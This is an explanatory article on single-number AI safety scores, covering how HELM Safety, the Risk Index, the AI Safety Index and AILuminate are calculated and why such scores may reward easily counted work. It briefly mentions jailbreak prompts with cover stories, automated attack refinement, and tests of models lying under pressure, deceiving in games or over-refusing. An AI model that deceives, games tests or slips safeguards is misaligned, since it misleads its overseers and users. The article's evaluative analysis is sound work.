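# Single scores for AI safety and the safety work they leave out

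## What a summary safety score is and how one is calculated

A summary safety score is a single number or grade for the safety of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or of the company that develops it. The publisher calculates it by combining many separate results, much as a university combines course marks into a grade point average. Several organisations now publish such scores for the large language models behind products like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models ranks models in HELM Safety (HELM stands for Holistic Evaluation of Language Models). The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, has a Risk Index. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades models with its AILuminate benchmark. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*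 (2026).

Critics of summary safety scores argue that they reward whatever is easy to count and pull effort and money away from safety work that is hard to measure. Defenders answer that without comparable numbers, nobody can show progress or hold a developer to account. Both arguments depend on what goes into a score and what is lost in calculating it.

Most summary scores start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's answers. In a safety benchmark, an item is often a harmful request, and the model earns credit for declining it. Company scorecards use a wider range of evidence, divided into indicators. Each indicator covers one thing about a company, such as whether its whistleblowing policy is public or how its main model did on a particular benchmark.

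The terms for describing what a score measures come from psychometrics, the study of psychological testing. The construct is the property a test should measure, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Construct validity is the degree to which a score tracks that property. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026), an audit of whether HELM Safety measures one thing, uses a strict definition from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid if and only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. When testers cannot measure a property directly, they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes its place. For example, the share of harmful test prompts that a model refuses is a proxy for how it will treat real users' requests.

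A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that nearly all models score near the top, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Stewart and colleagues found that three of HELM Safety's sets of harmful prompts were saturated, with average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 across the models on the leaderboard.

### Scores for models and grades for companies

HELM Safety and the Risk Index score models, and each result describes how one version of one system answered a set of tests. The Frontier Hazard Tracker, from the safety startup Gray Swan, also scores models and covers 17 benchmarks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The AI Safety Index instead grades companies, mostly using evidence that no test of a model could reveal, such as a firm's legal structure, its lobbying and its treatment of employees who report problems. eWeek's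 *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns readers against assuming that the company grades certify how safely individual models perform in use.

The distinction matters most for developers that publish their models' weights, the numerical parameters that anyone can then download and alter. Mistral, a French company that does this, complains in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the Index penalises open models, since the businesses that deploy them decide on the fine-tuning and can add their own safety controls. On that view, a grade for the developer doesn't cover the part of the finished product's safety that depends on the customer. The Index treats openness as a weakness because it also lets customers remove safeguards.

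### HELM Safety

HELM Safety, which Stanford introduced in November 2024, consists of five benchmarks:

- HarmBench contains 400 prompts that try to elicit harmful behaviour. Stanford uses it to test resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards.
- SimpleSafetyTests looks for critical safety failures in response to dangerous requests.
- AnthropicRedTeam tests how a model holds up under adversarial probing.
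- XSTest checks the balance between harmlessness and helpfulness, so a model that refuses innocent questions because they sound alarming loses marks.
- BBQ tests for social discrimination with questions that have a known correct answer.

A program scores BBQ by comparing the model's answers with the correct ones. On the other four benchmarks, two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rate each answer on a five-point scale. Stanford converts the results to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means safer, and takes the unweighted mean of the five benchmark scores.

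The Future of Life Institute copied the results for leading models on 31 May 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.94 on HarmBench, 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, 0.99 on BBQ and 0.94 on each of the other two tests. Their average is 0.96, which is the published score. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.97, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max Preview scored 0.98, and Mistral's large model came last with 0.67.

In that table, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a BBQ score of 0.00 and a mean of 0.87. The zero probably marks a missing result, because the five printed scores average 0.70, and the mean is 0.87 only when BBQ is excluded.

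### The Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety runs its own tests and publishes the results on a dashboard. Its Risk Index averages six tests of hazardous behaviour and ranks models from 0 to 100, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Lower scores are safer, the reverse of HELM Safety. The table gives the results for two models as the Future of Life Institute found them on 15 May 2026.

| Test | What a higher score means | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
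|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Red Teaming | Attackers get past the model's safeguards more often | 44.5 | 41.5 |
| Virology Capabilities Test, refusal set | The model gives more help with virology questions that have both peaceful and dangerous uses | 42.3 | 84.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, miscalibration | The model's stated confidence is further from its real accuracy on expert questions | 28.1 | 41.9 |
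| MASK | The model lies more readily under pressure | 17.1 | 9.9 |
| Machiavelli | The model deceives more in text-based games | 56.0 | 52.0 |
| TextQuests Harm | The model takes more needlessly harmful actions in text adventures | 20.8 | 24.4 |
| Average | | 34.8 | 42.3 |

In the virology row, a lower score is safer. This fits only the Center for AI Safety's description of the test as a measure of how useful the model is in answering hazardous questions. The Future of Life Institute describes the figure as the rate at which a model refuses those questions, which would make 84 a good result.

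Each of the six tests counts for one sixth of the average, whatever its units. A point of overconfidence on an academic exam counts as much as a point of helpfulness to someone asking about dangerous viruses. GPT-5.5 did better than Claude Opus 4.7 on three of the six tests, but its average is 7.5 points worse, and almost all of the gap comes from the virology questions.

Qwen 3.6 Max Preview has no result for Agent Red Teaming, and its average of 56.3 covers only the other five tests. Every model with a result on Agent Red Teaming scored 68 or higher, except Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the omission probably makes Qwen look safer.

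When the Center launched the dashboard in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score, 33.6. In the May 2026 figures, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest score among the models the Institute compared.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Index relies on expert judgement where the other two use a formula. The grades that follow come from its fourth and latest edition, published in July 2026, which covers nine companies. The Institute's staff chose 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains. They then gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it.

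Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, received the evidence. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched the reviewer's expertise. The grading sheets describe what each letter means. In Risk Assessment, for example, an A requires comprehensive, state-of-the-art evaluations with independent review, a C means partial assessments with little external input, and an F means no credible assessment. The Future of Life Institute sets no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer may treat one as decisive and ignore another.

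Each letter grade corresponds to a number on the scale of American grade point averages, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 0 for an F. A company's score in each domain is the mean of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the mean of its six domain scores. Axios points out that the Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. This matters for how harsh the grades are, but less for how the companies rank, because the same panel graded all of them.

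| Domain | Indicators | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | B- | C | C |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential Safety | 4 | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | B | C | C- |
| Information Sharing | 10 | B+ | B- | B- |
| Overall | 37 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) |

Meta follows with a D+ (1.32), then Z.ai with a D- (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud with a D- (0.87). Three companies failed: xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33). In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* of December 2025, xAI scored 1.17 and Meta 1.10. Such changes in score may be partly due to changes in the test, because the Institute has since added two indicators to Current Harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use.

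Weighting domains equally gives indicators unequal weights, because some domains have more indicators than others. Existential Safety, which covers a company's plans and research for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities, has four indicators, while Information Sharing has ten. If reviewers weighted all the indicators within a domain equally, each one in Existential Safety would count for 1/24 of the overall score and each one in Information Sharing for 1/60. The Institute concedes that its focus on documented practice may undervalue things like safety culture, which have no indicator of their own.

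### From one test item to a company's grade

HELM Safety includes HarmBench, and the AI Safety Index includes HELM Safety, so a model's answer to a single test item, such as a direct request for help with a chemical weapon, can affect a company's grade.

The two judges rate the model's answer, and the average of their ratings becomes the item's score. This score doesn't show the answer's wording or whether the judges disagreed. A score of 0.5 can mean that both judges saw a half-compliant answer, or that one saw a clean refusal and the other full compliance. Stanford publishes each judge's score for every item, so anyone who downloads the data can see where they disagreed.

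The item is then combined with the rest of HarmBench and can change the benchmark's score by at most 0.0025. The score doesn't record which kind of request the model got wrong. After setting aside two unusable items, Stewart and colleagues counted 199 direct requests, 99 requests embedded in a longer scenario and 100 that ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Of these items, 56 concern chemical or biological harm. A model that complied with all 56 and refused everything else would score about 0.86, almost the same as Gemini's 0.87. A model that failed only on requests for copyrighted song lyrics and book passages could score lower.

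HarmBench then makes up one fifth of the HELM Safety mean, so the chemical weapon request can shift the result by only 0.0005, too little to show up reliably in a figure with two decimals. The mean also doesn't show which benchmarks raised or lowered a model's score. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.1 have nearly identical means, 0.80 and 0.81. Yet V4 Pro scored 0.49 on BBQ, which tests for social discrimination, and 0.90 on XSTest, which tests the balance between caution and helpfulness, while GLM 5.1 scored 1.00 on BBQ and 0.46 on XSTest. A buyer who cared about either would want to know which model did badly on it.

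HELM Safety then enters the AI Safety Index as one of nine indicators under Current Harms. Three others are also benchmark collections, including the tests behind the Risk Index. The remaining five concern protection against the removal of safeguards, watermarking, user privacy, safety incidents and military use. The Institute's grading sheet prints HELM Safety's five benchmark scores beside their mean, so reviewers can still see the differences between DeepSeek and Z.ai. They cannot see results for a company's other models, because one flagship represents them all, and that flagship can differ from one part of the Index to another. The evidence on xAI comes from Grok 4.1 under Risk Assessment, Grok 4.2 for watermarking and Grok 4.3 for HELM Safety.

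No formula converts the HELM Safety mean into a domain grade, and the two were only loosely related in the July results. Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a mean of 0.87, but xAI received an F in Current Harms and Google DeepMind a C. Reviewers marked xAI down over reports that people had used Grok to generate sexual images, including images of minors. Alibaba Cloud had the highest HELM Safety mean and received a C-. Meta received a D- despite having no results on any of the four benchmark indicators. Human judgement thus accounts for some of what the tests leave out, but the Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far the reviewers disagreed or which indicators each of them stressed.

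The domain grade finally becomes one sixth of the company's overall score. If reviewers weighted all nine indicators equally and converted test results directly into grades, HELM Safety would make up 1/54 of the overall score, HarmBench 1/270, and the chemical weapon request about 1/108,000. A strong domain can make up for a weak one at this stage, as Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing partly does for its D+ in Existential Safety.

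Converting the final number into a letter also loses some information. The published scores and letters fit a pattern of rounding down. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- begins at 2.7. Rounding would also explain why Anthropic's printed domain letters average only 2.55. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The Institute's tables and Axios give it a C, although one passage in the Institute's text still says C+. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade remained a C.

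## The case for a single score

Defenders of summary scores accept that averaging loses detail, but they think the loss is worth it because researchers, buyers and the public will use one number and would ignore twenty. They often argue both that all developers should run the same tests and that someone should add up the results, which are separate proposals.

*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues mainly for common tests. It cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which evaluators had used only 12 on leading models by March 2024. Developers who reported safety results chose narrow, idiosyncratic sets of tests. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, had published results for five models without naming them. These are good reasons to run the same tests on every model and publish the results. But a profile, which reports a separate result for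 each risk without combining them, would solve the same problems.

### Measurement and research progress

The most direct argument for adding up the results comes from the Center for AI Safety, which publishes the Risk Index. In *Devising ML Metrics*, a 2022 essay drafted with help from Thomas Woodside, the Center's executive director, Dan Hendrycks, argues that metrics drive machine learning, so anyone who wants researchers to work on a problem must give them a way to measure it.

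A shared metric lets researchers compare very different methods. It also reveals improvements too small to notice otherwise, so researchers can build on them. The standard example is ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that gave image recognition researchers a common measure of accuracy. Many components of modern neural networks came from efforts to improve that measure. The computer scientist David Patterson summed this up as "For better or worse, benchmarks shape a field", and the Center's researchers have repeated his remark.

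Hendrycks then argues for a single number. Some researchers resist averaging the different parts of a benchmark. He calls this resistance "a very bad idea" because people are much more likely to use a benchmark with one headline result. Nobody can remember a dozen subtly different numbers, and few authors want to report eight. This argument is about adoption and doesn't show that the average is accurate. But adoption matters a great deal for a research tool, since a benchmark can't improve anything if nobody uses it.

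Summary scores vary in how well they meet Hendrycks' other criteria. He advises starting with tests on which models do badly, because researchers who see scores of 90% will assume there is little left to do. HELM Safety no longer meets that standard, because the leading models score close to the maximum. The Risk Index leaves more room for improvement. He also warns against relying on people to judge performance, which he takes as a sign that nobody has defined the problem well. The AI Safety Index relies on human judges, so this argument gives it little support.

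ImageNet was useful because models that did well on it also did well on other visual tasks. Safety benchmarks need a similar link to safety outside the test. The Center's researchers later found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly rose and fell with general capability.

### The "race to the top"

An early proposal for more safety benchmarks applied the same reasoning to competition between companies. AI companies want to impress people, so if the public came to find safety impressive, companies would compete on it in a "race to the top". Benchmarks could also influence researchers in China through ordinary scientific competition, without the politics of regulation. And they would give auditors a firmer basis for their judgments than discretion, which is a weak safeguard if the auditors are incompetent or have conflicting interests.

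The proposal supported comparable tests much more than a single score. It advised benchmark designers to almost never use the word "safety" in a benchmark's name and to prefer narrower labels such as "honesty" or "robustness". It warned that benchmarks can "rot" as models improve, and that companies might use outdated ones to play down real dangers.

Readers mostly welcomed the idea, and one noted that the Center for AI Safety was already offering up to $500,000 in prizes for benchmark ideas. Another strongly agreed but asked how to make benchmarks that developers couldn't game. Two years later, that reader withdrew the endorsement, having concluded that benchmarks whose results hold far beyond the test are very hard to make.

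According to the proposal, even bad benchmarks are probably better than none, because critics can easily find their faults and researchers will then drop the benchmarks. A critic took the opposite view in the discussion of *towards alignment auditing as a numbers go up science*, a later call for a similar approach to auditing models for hidden problems. Their intuition was that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics", because bad metrics actively mislead people. The critic argued that physicists after Galileo would have missed most of the progress that followed if they had simply competed to raise a score.

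The disagreement depends largely on whether researchers abandon bad benchmarks. Hendrycks, who favors measurement, gives a reason in his essay to doubt that they do. The most used benchmarks are the most likely to attract further use, so a flawed score that became popular early could last for years. HELM Safety still includes three saturated sets of prompts, and the AI Safety Index still uses HELM Safety.

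### AILuminate and the needs of buyers

Few buyers, legislators or journalists will read a system card, the long technical report that a developer publishes with a new model. Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, says in insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024) that companies are building AI into their products with no standardised way to evaluate its safety. He says AI models need industry-standard tests, as cars and planes do. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), he says the aim is a grade "that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with".

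AILuminate is the most standardised attempt to provide a single safety score. MLCommons launched it in December 2024 with support from the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit owned by a Singaporean government agency. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *AILUMINATE*. They want a single top-level grade because nontechnical people face yes-or-no questions, such as whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use.

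The benchmark covers 12 categories of hazard in three groups:

- **Physical hazards:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons such as nerve gas.
- **Nonphysical hazards:** intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy.
- **Contextual hazards:** sexual content and specialised advice, which may be harmless in some products and unacceptable in others.

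MLCommons wrote rules for each category on what a chatbot may say. An answer may describe chemical weapons, for example, but must not help anyone make them. Medical, legal, financial and electoral advice passes if it includes a disclaimer, and the judges don't check whether the advice is correct.

Three outside suppliers wrote the prompts. The official test has 12,000 prompts in each language, 1,000 for each category, and MLCommons keeps them secret so that developers can't train on them. A practice set of the same size lets developers find problems before the official test. Some prompts imitate a naive user who asks for harmful help outright, and others imitate a user who knows a little about safeguards and adds a cover story, such as claiming to be a safety researcher.

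A jury of several language models then judges whether each answer violates the rules. MLCommons keeps secret which models it uses and how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise use the same jury to filter a model's answers and get a perfect score. Ghosh and colleagues designed the jury to miss as few unsafe answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many safe ones.

The score, S, is the percentage of answers that the jury marks as unsafe:

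S = (unsafe answers ÷ all answers) × 100%

MLCommons divides this by the score of a reference system to get a ratio, S*. For the reference score, it takes the two best-performing openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their scores. The table shows the resulting grades, with an example in which the reference gives unsafe answers to 2% of the prompts.

| Grade | Rule | Unsafe answers out of 12,000 if the reference scores 2% |
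|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S is at most 0.1% | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | S* is at most 0.5 | 13 to 120 |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but below 3 | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more | 720 or more |

Only the Excellent grade has an absolute threshold. The other grades compare a system with small open models, and the method guarantees that at least two of those models earn Good or better, even if every chatbot on the market is dangerous. Yet MLCommons' FAQ *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls Good the "minimum acceptable level of safety" for a chatbot given the current state of the art. A buyer can learn from the grade which of two systems gave fewer unsafe answers, but not whether either is safe enough to use, which the yes-or-no grade was supposed to help buyers decide.

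A system's grade can also change when the system doesn't. A chatbot that gives unsafe answers to 1% of the prompts earns Very Good against a reference of 2%, but only Good once the reference improves to 1%. Ghosh and colleagues intend this, since it raises expectations over time, but a moving reference conflicts with Hendrycks' advice that a benchmark should stay comparable from year to year. To address this, MLCommons requires companies to state the benchmark's version and to label results from withdrawn versions obsolete.

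MLCommons says that a good grade means a system is "relatively safe, not that it is risk free", and that buyers shouldn't rely on it alone. The test doesn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request could score perfectly. HELM Safety uses XSTest to guard against this. The MLCommons test covers single questions and answers, and leaves out long conversations, social bias and expert attackers, who can do much better than the users it imitates. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval refined its attack prompts automatically and raised their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

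MLCommons has since extended the project. Its overview, *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, reports that 109 models have been tested across the AILuminate family of benchmarks. In June 2026, MLCommons still listed version 1.0 of the safety benchmark, although its question page describes a version 1.1. Public results covered English and French. A separate jailbreak benchmark was still a version 0.5 draft, and its report kept the models anonymous, so buyers couldn't use it to choose between products.

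One real argument for a single grade is that nonexperts who must decide quickly may read nothing else. Mattson's comparison with planes supports a single grade less well, because regulators certify an aircraft against many separate requirements, and strong wings don't compensate for a faulty engine. The comparison supports standard tests with a minimum for each risk, and an average can't guarantee that a model meets every minimum.

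### Public pressure

The Future of Life Institute worries that competition rewards companies for putting profit before safety. It hopes its AI Safety Index will counter this by making safety practices "visible and comparable", which would put reputational pressure on companies to meet higher standards.

An overall grade suits this purpose because a company can't easily distract from it by pointing to its best result. If only separate scores were published, Alibaba Cloud could have used its first place on HELM Safety to advertise itself as the safety leader, but its overall grade of D- rules that out. A single ranking also makes changes easy to report, such as Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh.

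However, an overall ranking puts less pressure on the company at the top. Anthropic could present its first place as a win, although critics can still point to its D+ in Existential Safety because the Institute also publishes domain grades. This kind of pressure requires comparable results, while a single number mainly makes it harder for weak companies to change the subject. The format doesn't determine whether companies respond by becoming safer.

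### Averaging and noise

Averaging several test results can reduce random error. Each result contains some, because a different choice of prompts or a second run of the same model would give a slightly different figure. If the tests have independent errors of about the same size, the typical error in their average is roughly that of one test divided by the square root of the number of tests.

Suppose a chatbot tested on AILuminate has a true rate of unsafe answers of 1% in every category. The typical random error is about 0.31 percentage points for one category's score, based on 1,000 prompts, and about 0.09 for the overall score, based on all 12,000. The difference matters most near the threshold for Excellent. That grade allows at most one unsafe answer in a category, so luck could easily decide the category's grade, while the overall grade allows 12.

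MLCommons says that the benchmark has enough prompts to limit the effect of false judgements, but more prompts can't correct a jury that leans in one direction, because its errors don't cancel out. Ghosh and colleagues consider the jury's errors the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and they warn that a result's margin of error can span several grades. They expect comparing the tested system with the reference system to remove much of the bias, because the jury wrongly flags safe answers from both.

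The comparison doesn't remove all of the jury's error. Suppose the true rates of unsafe answers are 0.4% for a chatbot and 1% for the reference. The ratio is 0.4, which earns Very Good. If the jury also flags 1% of safe answers by mistake, the measured rates become about 1.4% and 2%. The ratio rises to 0.7, and the grade drops to Good. Even a chatbot that never gave an unsafe answer would have a measured rate of 1%, above the 0.1% threshold for Excellent.

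Averaging also assumes that the tests measure roughly the same thing. A chatbot that gave unsafe answers to 12% of the weapons prompts and to none of the others would have an overall score of 1%. So would one that failed 1% of the time in every category. Both scores are very precise, but the two chatbots pose quite different dangers. The statistical argument therefore supports combining many prompts about one risk, and perhaps several benchmarks that measure the same thing, but it gives little support for combining different risks.

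### Stated and unstated weights

The last argument for a single score is that people will form an overall view even if nobody publishes a score. When a hospital chooses between two chatbots, it decides how much privacy matters compared with, say, resistance to misuse. If the hospital never writes those weights down, nobody can check them. A published formula at least lets critics see the weights and dispute them.

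Each of AILuminate's twelve categories has 1,000 prompts, so each counts for one twelfth of the overall score. An answer that helps someone make nerve gas therefore counts as much as financial advice without a disclaimer. Few people would choose those weights deliberately. Ghosh and colleagues distinguish a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from a risk, which also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. Their score counts hazardous answers but doesn't account for likelihood or severity. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of the field, recommends bringing benchmarks closer to established risk management, with better probabilistic metrics and a clear account of what benchmarks can't measure.

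The AI Safety Index benefits less from this argument, because its reviewers weigh the indicators within each domain privately.

Being open about weights doesn't require everyone to use the same ones. A company making a children's app and a publisher of adult fiction would reasonably weight sexual content differently. The hazard standard by Ghosh and colleagues lets users leave out contextual categories that don't apply to their product. But the official test requires all 12 categories, and the top-level grade combines them the same way for every buyer. If MLCommons published the percentage of unsafe answers in each category, buyers could apply their own weights and still get a single score.

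## The case that a single score rewards what is easy to count

Buyers can reweight a score only if somebody has measured the things they care about. Critics of summary scores worry most about safety work that produces no figures, such as research on problems that nobody can yet state clearly, or staff routinely reporting their own mistakes. They argue that a published score draws effort away from this work even when every number in it is accurate and nobody cheats. The argument comes from economics and the study of public programmes, and is decades older than AI safety scores.

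### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who joined the Bank of England in 1968. His research there found a stable relationship between the amount of money people in Britain held, their incomes and interest rates. This was one reason the Bank dropped its direct limits on bank lending in 1971, expecting to control the money supply through interest rates instead. The relationship broke down within a couple of years, as the money supply grew much faster than it implied. Goodhart thinks this happened in large part because banks, now free to compete for customers, began to offer much better interest on deposits than they had in the period his figures came from.

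Goodhart turned such experiences into a general rule at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in July 1975. As Goodhart (2006) words it, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reprints a passage in which he calls the rule a "humorous, throwaway line" and adds that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the quantities that central banks had chosen as targets.

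A safety benchmark can become a worse proxy for safety once developers try to improve their scores on it. Suppose that, among models whose developers have never seen a certain test, those that refuse more of its harmful prompts are also more careful with real users. A developer who then trains a model to refuse those prompts may raise its score without making it any more careful.

Under Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in the 1970s, the more decision-makers rely on a number, the more pressure people feel to corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. This distortion goes beyond Goodhart's law because it harms even people who never look at the number and so can't be misled by it.

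Campbell's examples include both cheating and honest but misdirected effort. In Texarkana, a school programme paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. At an employment office, managers who rated staff by the number of cases they handled got quick, ineffective interviews. When managers counted successful placements instead, staff concentrated on the people who were easiest to place and neglected those who most needed help. The critics of AI safety scores mainly fear this second kind of failure, which doesn't require anyone to falsify anything and which secret test questions can't prevent.

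Campbell admitted that most of his evidence was anecdotal, and neither law predicts how large the distortion will be. Researchers make similar complaints about AI benchmarks. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 studies of the shortcomings of benchmarks and found misaligned incentives and gaming among the recurring problems. They searched only for work mainly critical of benchmarks, so their review shows the range of complaints but not how often the problems occur.

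### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) presents an economic model of why honest people would shift their effort toward what is measured, and when this does harm. In the model, an employer can't watch an employee work and pays according to results. Earlier models of this kind usually gave the employee one task, but this one adds others, some of which the employer can't measure.

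Their main example is a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and more on the basic skills tested. Both sides can be right, because a bonus affects both how hard people work and how they divide their time.

In the simplest version, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the school can test, and higher-level thinking, which it can't. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each point of measured performance. The teacher adds effort to each task until a little more would cost more in time and trouble than it brings in. Holmstrom and Milgrom then work out the bonus that produces the greatest combined benefit for school and teacher:

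Best bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂) ÷ (1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂² ÷ C₂₂))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- B₁ and B₂ are the school's gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task.
- C₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task makes further effort on the other more costly. It is positive if the tasks compete for the teacher's time.
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ show how quickly the cost of further effort on each task rises as the teacher does more of it.
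- r is the teacher's dislike of risk, and σ² is the amount of random error in the test.

The top line is the gain from more teaching of basic skills minus the loss from less teaching of higher-level thinking. The bottom line reduces the bonus when the test is noisy, because noise makes the teacher's income depend on luck.

Suppose the test has no random error and both kinds of teaching are equally valuable, so B₁ and B₂ are both 1. If the tasks don't affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus is 1. If C₁₂ is half of C₂₂, the best bonus falls to 0.5. If C₁₂ equals C₂₂, it falls to zero, even though basic skills are worth teaching. A better test of basic skills wouldn't change this, because the problem is that the other task has no test.

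The result reverses when the two tasks help each other. C₁₂ is then negative, and the best bonus rises above 1. Some safety work may fit this case, because engineers who build tools for running a benchmark can also use them to explore failures that no benchmark covers. A reward for the benchmark would then make the other work easier. The critics' argument depends on the two tasks competing for the same people, computers and money.

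Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case in which the best bonus is always zero. A homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. The job is worthless if the builder ignores these qualities. A builder on a fixed fee will willingly do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the homeowner can ask for some of each. If the homeowner offers even the smallest bonus for finishing on time, the builder puts all the effort into that, because an hour spent on anything else earns nothing extra.

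This case assumes that a builder will do some good work without a bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom defend the assumption for people, who may enjoy their work up to a point. It is less convincing for AI companies. Competition may reward them for putting profit before safety, as the Future of Life Institute fears. If a company would do very little safety work anyway, a narrow incentive would displace little of it. Such a company would also care how it divides its effort, and would probably favour safety work that makes its products easier to sell.

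An employer decides both what to measure and how large a bonus to pay, but the publisher of an AI safety score decides only what to measure. Customers, investors and legislators decide how much a good result is worth to an AI company. A "weak incentive" here means that these readers treat the score as minor evidence. The publisher can encourage this, for example by refusing to print a ranking, but can't control it.

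Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence about contracts. Firms that sold electronic components tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents when individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food companies usually gave the managers of their own restaurants no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while people who ran nearly identical restaurants as franchises kept at least 90% of sales after royalties. Both patterns fit the theory that employers avoid strong rewards when important work is hard to measure, but they don't show how employees would have spent their time under a different contract. Showing how safety scores affected work at AI companies requires evidence about what laboratories and funders did after the scores appeared.

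### A worked example

Suppose a company has ten units of effort to divide between measured safety work, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, and unmeasured safety work, such as securing its computers. The score equals the measured effort, but the real value is the square root of the product of the two kinds of effort, so a company that completely neglects one kind gets no value from the other.

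| Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | Score | Real value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.0 |

A company that moves from an even split to 8 and 2 raises its score by 60%, while the real value falls from 5 to 4. Someone who saw only the score would think safety had improved a great deal.

The harm grows as the company moves further from an even split. Moving the first unit raises the score by 20% and lowers the value by about 2%. Moving the last two units, from 8 and 2 to 10 and 0, raises the score by 25% and eliminates all the remaining value. The damage could therefore be small if a score mildly influences budgets, and large if it decides contracts or regulation.

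The effect of a score also depends on where a company starts. A company that spends 2 units on measured work and 8 on unmeasured work would improve both its score and its real safety by splitting them evenly. Defenders of scores could reasonably say that some developers began by neglecting basic tests, and that pressure to pass them helped.

The example also keeps total effort fixed at ten. A company that spends only 2 units on each kind of work gets a value of 2. If embarrassment over a poor score leads it to add 6 units of measured work and no unmeasured work, the value doubles to 4. For a company that already spends 5 units on each, raising measured effort to 8 does not lower the value as long as unmeasured effort stays above about 3.1. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether scores increase safety budgets or only move money within them.

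The result depends on the assumption, built into the square root, that each kind of work is essential to the other. If the value were the average of the two efforts, moving from 5 and 5 to 8 and 2 would not change it. The assumption seems reasonable for security, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection once a thief has the weights and can remove that training. The assumption is harder to defend for theoretical research that may never be useful.

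### What the AI Safety Index leaves out

Publishers choose what to count before any company reacts to a score. A publisher that wants to compare companies needs evidence about all of them, so it tends to choose subjects for which evidence exists. The Future of Life Institute says it designed the indicators for its AI Safety Index around what companies disclose and concentrated on areas where it could identify meaningful differences between them. It describes the result as a subset of important practices, not a complete account of safety.

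The Institute's own example of a practice missing from the Index is spending on cybersecurity to protect model weights. Companies rarely disclose this spending, so the Institute can't assess it. The Index instead covers how companies assess the cybersecurity risks that their models create. A company could study carefully whether its model can break into other people's computers and still leave its own computers badly protected.

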